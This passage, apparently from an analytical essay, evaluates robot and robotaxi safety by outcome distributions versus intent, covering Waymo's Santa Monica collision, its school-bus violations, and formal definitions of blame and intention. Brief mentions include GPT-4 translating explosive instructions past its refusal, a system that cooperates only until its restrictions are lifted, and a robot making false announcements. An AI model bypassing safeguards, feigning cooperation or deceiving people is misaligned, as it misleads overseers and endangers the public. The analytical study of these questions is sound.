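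Simulations that script the other car can miss the software's effect on rear-end crashes. In simulation, the software could not prevent these crashes because the car behind followed its script whatever the software did. On the road, Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often than human drivers were, perhaps because they brake more predictably, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

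The road record also includes crashes caused by Waymo's car, which the Chandler crashes could not include. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. That is rare, at most one crash in five million miles, but the simulated car started none. Waymo's crash rate was also 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, the area that includes Chandler, but only 35% below it in San Francisco.

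Teoh and colleagues provide an outside assessment, but still depend on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies for the crash descriptions. Their judgments about which crashes to count are subjective. The human crash rate they use includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than NIEON. Their results also apply only to Waymo, whose mileage has grown considerably since the study period ended.

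Fatal crashes, which the Chandler study examined, are still too rare for this comparison. Waymo's driverless cars had none in the 50 million miles. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, they would have had about 1.1 on average, with a 33% chance of having none. It would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's rate is below the human rate.

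## The Santa Monica robotaxi collision and the school bus violations

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the company said that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder. Over the previous four months, its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and the company pointed out in its defence that they had not hit anyone. The Santa Monica case had a much worse outcome, but the school bus violations are clearer evidence of a fault in the policy.

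### The collision on 24th Street

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, an empty robotaxi was driving along 24th Street after dropping off a passenger in front of an elementary school. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road, between the front of that car and a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

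The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. A car going 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. The preliminary report doesn't give the robotaxi's speed in the 15 mph zone or establish whether it was still accelerating after its last turn.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, describes the scene slightly differently in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). In its account, the girl was behind a double-parked SUV, and other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the robotaxi, describes a queue at a stop sign. Anyone rebuilding the scene in a simulator should probably follow the video, but in both versions there were signs that a child might step out.

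Police said the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may affect how a court divides fault, but it matters less for judging the policy, which has to handle children who cross in the wrong place.

### Waymo's defence and Koopman's objection

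Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph at impact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo calls the difference a "material safety benefit". If the figures are right, the benefit would be real, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

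Other facts also favour Waymo. The robotaxi was driving 8 mph below the limit. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, says that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day, and one of its remote staff called 911.

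However, both impact speeds come from Waymo, and the NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give an impact speed. Waymo is also comparing one real outcome with one simulated outcome, and the software may have braked a little earlier or later than it usually does.

Koopman (2026), who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects to where the comparison starts in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argues that models like Waymo's NIEON, which take over the car at the speed the software chose, measure only how a driver reacts once a hazard is visible, not whether the driver should already have been more careful. A careful and competent person would expect children to appear between cars outside a school at drop-off time, and would slow down before seeing one.

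Koopman makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman replies that a driver who had just seen someone park on a busy shopping street might have slowed down or moved over.

Koopman contrasts the careful human with a robot that drives at the posted limit until it sees a collision coming. About a month later, the NTSB reported that this robotaxi had been traveling at 17 mph, well below the limit. But it may have been going slowly only because it had recently turned a corner, and Waymo gave no reason for the speed in its statement. Koopman's objection therefore still holds, though the facts are more favorable to Waymo than his contrast suggests.

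### A simplified braking calculation

Elementary physics gives a rough idea of how much the approach speed could matter. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The distance in which the robotaxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph would therefore take the same amount off the square of any other starting speed:

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car that began braking at the same point from less than 15.9 mph would have stopped before it reached the girl. The robotaxi was going only about 1 mph faster.

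The same method works for Waymo's model human, if that driver also approached at 17 mph and braked equally hard. Slowing to 14 mph takes only 17² − 14² = 93 off the square of the speed. The missing 160 is the cost of starting to brake later. If the delay stays the same, this cost shrinks in proportion to the approach speed v, so the human's impact speed u is given by

u² = v² − 253 + 160 × (v / 17)

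and the human stops in time if the right-hand side is zero or less.

| Approach speed | Waymo's software | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | Hits at 19 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
| 17 mph (actual speed, Waymo's figures) | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph (the limit 40 feet earlier) | Stops in time | Hits at 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Hits at 6 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

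On these assumptions, the software's quicker response let it do as well at 17 mph as an attentive human would have done at 13 mph. A human who had slowed to 11 mph because of the queue would have avoided hitting the girl, despite reacting later than the software. Waymo's claim and Koopman's objection can therefore both be correct.

The calculation is too simple to decide what would have happened, because it ignores at least three things:

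- Reaction distance: a slower car covers less ground before its brakes take effect. If the software needed half a second to respond and then braked as hard as the NIEON model does, the threshold would rise from 15.9 to about 16.3 mph.
- Timing: the girl came from the robotaxi's left, and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. A car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping. A car that arrived ten seconds later would probably never have met her, but that would be luck and no credit to a slower driver.
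- Exact impact speed: "under 6 mph" could mean 4 mph, which would put the threshold at 16.5 mph. If investigators find that the real figure was 8 mph, the threshold drops to 15 mph.

Driving more cautiously would have added little time. Driving 100 metres past the queue takes about 13 seconds at 17 mph, 15 seconds at 15 mph and 20 seconds at 11 mph. A policy can't slow the car everywhere a child might appear, but a line of cars outside a school at half past eight is an unusually good reason to expect one.

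### Where the re-run should start

NHTSA is investigating how the robotaxi approached the scene as well as how it reacted. The agency opened its investigation to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children around. It expects to examine how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether the software obeys speed limits there, and what Waymo did after the impact.

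To answer NHTSA's question, an evaluator should start the rollouts no later than the passenger's drop-off, so that the software chooses its own speed past the queue. In each rollout, the evaluator would randomly vary whether a child gets out, from which car, and when. Most rollouts would contain no collision, and a few might contain a worse collision than the real one.

This also explains how the same collision can look both lucky and unlucky. Koopman says everyone involved was lucky it wasn't fatal. The collision was also bad luck compared with the mornings when a robotaxi passes such a queue and no child runs out. Both descriptions could be right, but neither shows whether 17 mph was a reasonable speed.

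Starting the simulation even earlier would let the evaluator judge whether the robotaxi should have been there at all. Koopman suggests that Waymo should arguably have kept away from schools while it was under criticism over school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop operating there from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). A company that won't change its driving policy can still reduce harm by keeping its cars out of situations that the policy handles badly.

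Neither agency appears to have published final findings on the Santa Monica collision. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times on 20 November, mentions both investigations but reports no result. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause, so any judgment about the robotaxi's caution is provisional.

### Passing school buses without a collision

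Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened already, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

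By 20 November, the Austin district had documented 19 illegal passes. In one, the car drove on "while the student was still in the road", according to the district's letter, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By late January, the counts had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

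Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Waymo's software includes a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on. Every car with the new software had this fault, so the passes had a common cause.

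Waymo acknowledged in the filing that passing a stopped bus may increase the risk of a collision, but said that no such collisions had occurred and that the sensors for detecting people still worked while the car was passing. The second point is the better defence, because it concerns what the car would do if a child stepped out. It is a limited defence, though, because in Santa Monica, on Waymo's own account, the software detected the child immediately and braked hard, but the car still hit her. A slower car has a better chance of avoiding a collision, and in the first known school bus incident the car had slowed to 5 mph, from which it could brake hard to a stop in about 30 centimetres.

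The absence of collisions is weak evidence on its own. If none of the 32 passes in Austin and Atlanta ended in a collision, the clean-record formula gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 9% on the collision rate for such passes. The hospital's policy B, which injures someone in 2% of its passages, would complete 32 passages without an injury about half the time. Passes with children in the road would also be far more dangerous than the rest.

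### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the company's November software updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman disputes Waymo's claims that its cars are better and says the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse, though he doesn't show the calculation.

Human drivers break this law often. Austin's school district has recorded thousands of violations in the school year, and officials attribute the vast majority to people, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. But there are far more human drivers than robotaxis in Austin. To compare them, an evaluator has to divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it met. Waymo says its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide, which is too vague to give a rate for Austin.

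Waymo has also responded to questions about the school bus violations by citing its overall record, including a claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that is correct, Waymo judged each group of conflicts separately in its own earlier testing programme, and by that standard a good record elsewhere would not excuse the violations.

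An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how low the human standard can be. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three human drivers went past. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth driver passed while it waited. The assistant answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus, and so did the driver behind it.

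Five of the six vehicles that broke the law had human drivers, so the robotaxi may have done no worse than the local average, though it did worse than a driver who obeyed the signals. The incident also complicates re-running a policy from its file, because the robotaxi's decision depended on a person in Michigan. The evaluator would need to know how often remote assistants give wrong answers in such cases, and whether the software should accept an answer that conflicts with what its cameras show.

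### Did the fix work?

Waymo updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, although it knew of no collisions. Waymo was already judging the policy by its conduct, because the recall covered every car that ran the faulty software, including those that had never passed a bus illegally. Cameras on the buses helped make this possible by recording violations that would otherwise have left no evidence.

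The violations continued. Austin's school district had reported a 20th violation by 1 December, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to the Reuters report *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

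The fix may have worked even though most incidents came after it. Waymo had widely deployed the faulty software for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose there were 20 violations in the first two months and 30 in the next twelve. Most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 2.5. Waymo's lack of citations is equally hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped buses its cars encountered, especially because schools close for the summer.

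The fix may also have corrected the fault it was designed for and left others in place. The software had been driving on to avoid blocking a bus, and Waymo stopped it from doing so. On 12 January, the car drove on for a different reason, because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. An evaluator could look for remaining faults by re-running every recorded violation with the updated software, keeping the bus and its signals fixed and redrawing the traffic, the children and the assistant's answer.

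These rollouts should count every illegal pass as a failure, whether or not it ends in a collision. Estimating the danger of each pass is harder. To show that fewer than one illegal pass in a thousand ends in a collision, Waymo would need 2,995 illegal passes without a collision, the same number of failure-free trials as for the hospital's robots. It can't run those trials on real streets with real children, so it would have to rely on simulation, including a model of how children behave when they expect traffic to stop.

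## Whether scoring outcome distributions settles the conflict between outcome and intent

Outcome and intent conflict when a careful agent does harm or a careless one does none, as when A's robot hit the visitor and B's robot passed an empty side corridor. Ten thousand rollouts resolve the conflict for those two policies, because the one that drives more carefully also has the lower harm rate. But a policy can have a very low harm rate for a bad reason, and to find that reason an evaluator has to run the policy in situations it would rarely or never meet in service.

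### The harm rate as a measure of character

Averaging over re-runs removes the luck of a single passage and leaves a disposition. Much of what people want to know when they ask about intent is also a disposition. For example, a hospital will expect a porter who ran someone over to do it again if it learns he did it on purpose, but not if it learns he slipped.

*Consequentialism and Accidents*, an online forum discussion, starts with a man who tries to kill 100 people but accidentally saves them. Consequentialism, the view that results make actions right or wrong, seems to rate him as highly as someone who saves 100 people deliberately. One participant replies that the problem disappears "when you integrate over all possible worlds". If the would-be killer is at all competent, his actions tend to get people killed, even though they saved lives this time.

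Another participant has never heard of a consequentialism that counts things that didn't happen, and suspects that this is virtue ethics, the judging of character, under a misleading name. Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, considers a version that does count them. It judges every possible action, including the one performed, by what would follow from it. Otherwise a judge would assess the performed action by its real results but the alternatives by hypothetical ones. A hospital would make this mistake if it compared A's real accident with B's simulated harm rate.

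The first participant answers that his own view, which he calls "policy consequentialism", may recommend the same conduct as virtue ethics. The difference is that his view gives moral worth to outcomes, while virtue ethics gives it to the policies themselves.

*Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* defends the virtue side, arguing that an evaluator should examine a machine's internal states and ignore results beyond the machine's control. It concedes in a footnote that a consequentialist can also deal with moral luck by considering a large number of trials, so the two sides agree about A's accident.

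Scoring outcome distributions and virtue ethics can disagree about honesty. The Stoic paper treats not misleading anyone as part of justice, even when misleading them would turn out well. Suppose a robot plays a false announcement that the side corridor is closed, and nobody steps out. Its harm rate is zero, so an evaluator who scores only injuries will rank it first, while a Stoic will call it dishonest. The evaluator could deduct points for false announcements, but couldn't justify the deduction from the injury figures. Judging by outcome distributions therefore matches virtue ethics only if the score covers everything a virtuous agent would care about.

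### Blame without intent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame and intention separately in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. To measure blame, they compare the action taken, a, with each alternative, a′. Let δ be the amount by which a makes the bad outcome more likely than a′ does, or zero if it doesn't. The degree of blame relative to a′ is

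δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where c is what an action costs the agent. The number N must be larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less they excuse. The overall degree of blame is the highest value for any alternative. Costs matter because few people would blame Bob for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life.

The hospital's action is its choice of policy. Suppose the robot could also stay in the loading bay, and that the losses, in arbitrary units, come from late or missed deliveries.

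| Choice | Injuries per passage | Cost | Blame if N = 10 | Blame if N is very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed (B) | 2% | 0 | 0.0171 | 0.02 |
| Slow down (A) | 0.1% | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Stay in the loading bay | 0% | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, costs no longer reduce blame, and the degree of blame equals the harm rate. Anyone who accepts this definition can read blame almost directly from the outcome distribution, and the actual outcome does not affect it.

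An agent may be judged by probabilities other than its own. A drunk driver may believe that an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning about a drug. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have assigned had he read it. For a robot's manufacturer, the equivalent is the harm rate from the rollouts it could have run before the first delivery.

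This measure leaves out what the agent was trying to do. By this definition, someone who diverts a runaway trolley to save five people, killing one, is fully to blame for that death, although he didn't intend it.

### A policy that attacks people and always fails

A policy can attack every visitor it sees and still have no injuries in its rollouts, as with the policy that steered at people behind a glass wall. If a mechanical governor keeps the robot below walking pace, for example, everyone gets out of the way. The policy's degree of blame for injury is then also zero, because no policy could injure anyone at that speed.

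Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, unaware that Black was ready to persuade him to shoot Smith if he didn't use the poison. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died anyway, and Jones's degree of blame is zero even though he intended to kill. They find this reasonable, but add that in realistic cases nobody can be certain that someone like Black would succeed, and any doubt restores some blame.

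The governor isn't certain to work either. Suppose it fails on one passage in a thousand, and that the robot then hits 90% of the people behind the corner. If somebody is there in 5% of passages, the robot injures someone in 0.0045% of all passages. That is less than a twentieth of A's rate, so a hospital that chose by harm rate alone would still buy the robot that attacks people.

A defender of outcome distributions can reply that this robot would cause fewer injuries in this hospital. But its safety comes from the governor, and the manufacturer may install the same policy on a faster robot. In rollouts without the governor, the policy would hit 90% of the people behind the corner, compared with 2% for A. In this case, the worry about intent was largely about situations the evaluator had left out.

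### Stopping for the person or for the bumper

Two more policies have equal harm rates for different reasons. In a test where a person always stands in the robot's way, each policy injures that person in 0.1% of runs. The camera policy stops because it detects a person, while the bumper policy keeps going until a pressure strip registers the first light contact.

The evaluator now feeds both policies a constant reading of "no contact". The camera policy still injures 0.1% of people, but the bumper policy injures 30%. The test needs few runs, because at that rate the bumper policy would complete nine runs without an injury only about 4% of the time. Unplugging the strip would be a worse test, since many robots halt when a sensor goes dead, and the bumper policy would look safe.

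The effect on the forecast depends on how often the strip fails. If it fails in 1% of encounters, the bumper policy's real harm rate is about 0.4%, four times the camera policy's. If it never fails, the two rates stay equal, but the hospital has still learned that only one of the robots responds to people.

Judson and colleagues ask similar questions about the software of a simulated car that crashed after a truck blocked its view of a pedestrian. A system managing the intersection had misclassified the pedestrian as a cyclist and sent the car a misleading warning. The investigators ask whether a correct warning would have made the car brake harder, and whether the car did brake harder when it detected the pedestrian. If a correct warning would not have affected the car's braking either, the system's mistake does little to excuse the car.

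Trained agents do differ in this way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, and an agent trained on such levels learns to run to the end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end. An agent trained with coins in many places went to the coin wherever it was. On ordinary levels, an observer couldn't tell which of the two agents was trying to reach the coin.

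### Formal tests of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two steps. The first formalises the test already applied to B's hurry, which fixes a result in advance and checks whether the agent would still prefer its action. An agent intends to affect a set of outcomes O by doing a if, for some alternative a′,

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with O fixed as a would have made it

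and no smaller set would do. (O may also be part of a larger set that meets both conditions, for agents with several motives.) In the second step, the agent intends a particular result if it thinks that result possible and likes no other possible result better. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation therefore intended to affect the patient's survival but did not intend the death.

Ward and colleagues object that the second step can give the wrong answer. They imagine an algorithm that shows addictive videos to keep a user watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm, though it can't make this happen. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user falls asleep. Under their own definition, an agent intends a result only in settings where it believes its action makes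 a difference.

Because a network's beliefs are hard to read, they add a behavioural version, in which the evaluator guarantees a result and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They use this test to conclude that only the second CoinRun agent intended to get the coin. The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read naively, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but it probably refused because the extra sentence alerted it to what the text was.

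The behavioural test has nothing to work on while the attacking robot's governor is in place, because no injury occurs. A method by Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, makes this limit explicit. For a given situation, they calculate the highest and lowest probabilities of harm that any reasonable policy could produce. The difference between them is the scope of agency, and the intention-quotient shows where the actual policy falls in that range:

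(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A quotient near 1 is evidence of intent only if the scope is large. Suppose somebody is behind the corner, the most harmful policy would hit them 95% of the time, and the safest never would. The quotient is then 0.02 for A, 0.42 for B, and 0.95 for the attacking policy without its governor. With the governor on, the scope is zero and the method reports too little evidence to judge intent, which is better than giving the policy a perfect score.

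*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the method, uses a simulated car that hits a pedestrian to show why one episode may not be enough to judge intent. In the recorded collision, the car had too little influence over the result to support a conclusion. Varying the scene produced enough evidence that the car had been trying to hit the pedestrian.

The quotient is still calculated entirely from outcome probabilities. A policy that raced towards a charging point just beyond the spot where visitors step out could score almost as high as the attacking policy. The evaluator would have to move the charging point to find out whether the robot was heading for it or for the visitors.

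### If two policies behave alike in every situation

Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test for intent agrees with their definition of intent in terms of beliefs and goals if the agent always does what is best for it, however the world changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The intent of such an agent can be determined from its behaviour. Real policies only approximate this, so two of them could behave alike under every change of sensor, speed or surroundings and still differ internally.

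That difference may matter in law. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. According to the paper, this doesn't require planning, and a policy rewarded for a result could plausibly count as wanting it. Belief is more doubtful if the policy contains no model of what its actions lead to. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using a definition of intent that it calls behavioural rather than mentalistic. A court that required belief might find intent in only one of two robots that behave identically, but that finding wouldn't help the hospital predict future injuries.

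*Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* gives two reasons to look inside a machine anyway. First, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a superintelligent system that creates and destroys conscious simulated people within its own workings, and such a system might look harmless from outside. But the wrong there is the harm to the simulated people, which a complete score would include. Second, a system might cooperate only until somebody lifts its restrictions. That system would behave differently in a situation nobody has tried yet. An evaluator can't try every situation, so inspecting the network can provide evidence about the untested ones.

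The question is easier when the intent belongs to people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) reports Ashton's proposal to base criminal liability on the developers' indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what they meant to achieve. B's developers wanted punctual deliveries. B is unlikely to injure anyone on any one passage, but it can be expected to cause about 200 injuries over 10,000 passages, and developers who have seen the rollouts know this. But the same reasoning applies to A's developers, because A has only about a one in 22,000 chance of injuring nobody in 10,000 passages. So near-certainty can't be enough for guilt, and a court would also have to ask whether a safer policy was available at a reasonable cost.

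### Where the luck goes

Judging intentions instead of results doesn't get rid of luck because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, luck also affects what people intend. Judging outcome distributions doesn't get rid of it either. A robot's score still depends partly on which situations it happens to be assigned, unless the evaluator tests every copy of a policy on the same situations.

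Luck also enters through training. Suppose a training recipe produces a policy like A nine times out of ten and a policy like B the tenth time. Two manufacturers each use the recipe once, and the first gets A while the second gets B. The second manufacturer's policy scores far worse in rollouts, although both manufacturers did the same thing. An evaluator could also re-run the training, which would give the recipe an average harm rate of 0.29% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%). This average is fairer for comparing recipes, but the hospital installs one finished policy and needs that policy's rate.

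Virtue ethicists have long accepted this kind of luck. Aristotle held that people become virtuous through the right upbringing, which they don't choose, but he still judged their characters.

The rest comes from the evaluator's choice of situations. The manufacturers of A and C don't control whether the evaluator samples the night shift, which favours A, or visiting hours, which favour C. Zimmerman's and Peels's accounts don't determine which situations to sample, and neither do the facts of the accident, because of the reference class problem. If the evaluator publishes the distribution of situations in advance, manufacturers can at least prepare for it or object to it.

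### What the accident still decides

Unlike the people B might have hit on another day, the visitor whom A's robot hit has a claim, however low A's harm rate is. Where the law compensates only for negligence, A's good record in simulation could even weaken her case, because it is evidence against negligence. The hospital can avoid this by promising to pay for any injury its robots cause, regardless of fault.

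Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which includes the thought that it would have been much better had he acted otherwise, and often a wish to make amends. A bystander may be just as sad about the death but doesn't feel agent-regret, because he didn't cause it. Ten thousand rollouts in which the same driving almost never killed anyone could show the driver that he wasn't reckless, but they would give him no reason to feel like a bystander, because he still killed the child.

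Susan Wolf calls the willingness to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions a "nameless virtue". She compares it to generosity, since it means giving more than justice requires. Michael Moore thinks this concedes too much, because if people should blame themselves more when they cause more harm, there is no good reason left to deny moral luck. Wolf's supporters can reply that taking responsibility for an accident is different from deserving blame for it. The driver's case supports them, because people can think he should contact the child's family without thinking he drove badly.

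A's robot can't feel agent-regret. The Stoic paper suggests that a machine could keep a memory of its mistakes to do better next time. That would be useful, but it would do nothing for the visitor. The person whose position is closest to the lorry driver's is probably the manager who put the robot in the corridor. She may have been right to choose A, but she should still visit the injured woman and apologise.

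The accident is also evidence about the simulator. Suppose the simulator had put the injury rate at one in a million passages, and the hospital was 99% sure that this was right but thought that otherwise the rate would be one in a thousand. An injury within the first 1,000 passages would raise the probability that the simulator is wrong from 1% to about 86%. If the simulator had predicted A's actual rate of 0.1%, the same accident would have been no surprise. An evaluator whose simulator gave the accident almost no chance of happening should find out what the simulator left out before running the policy another ten thousand times.
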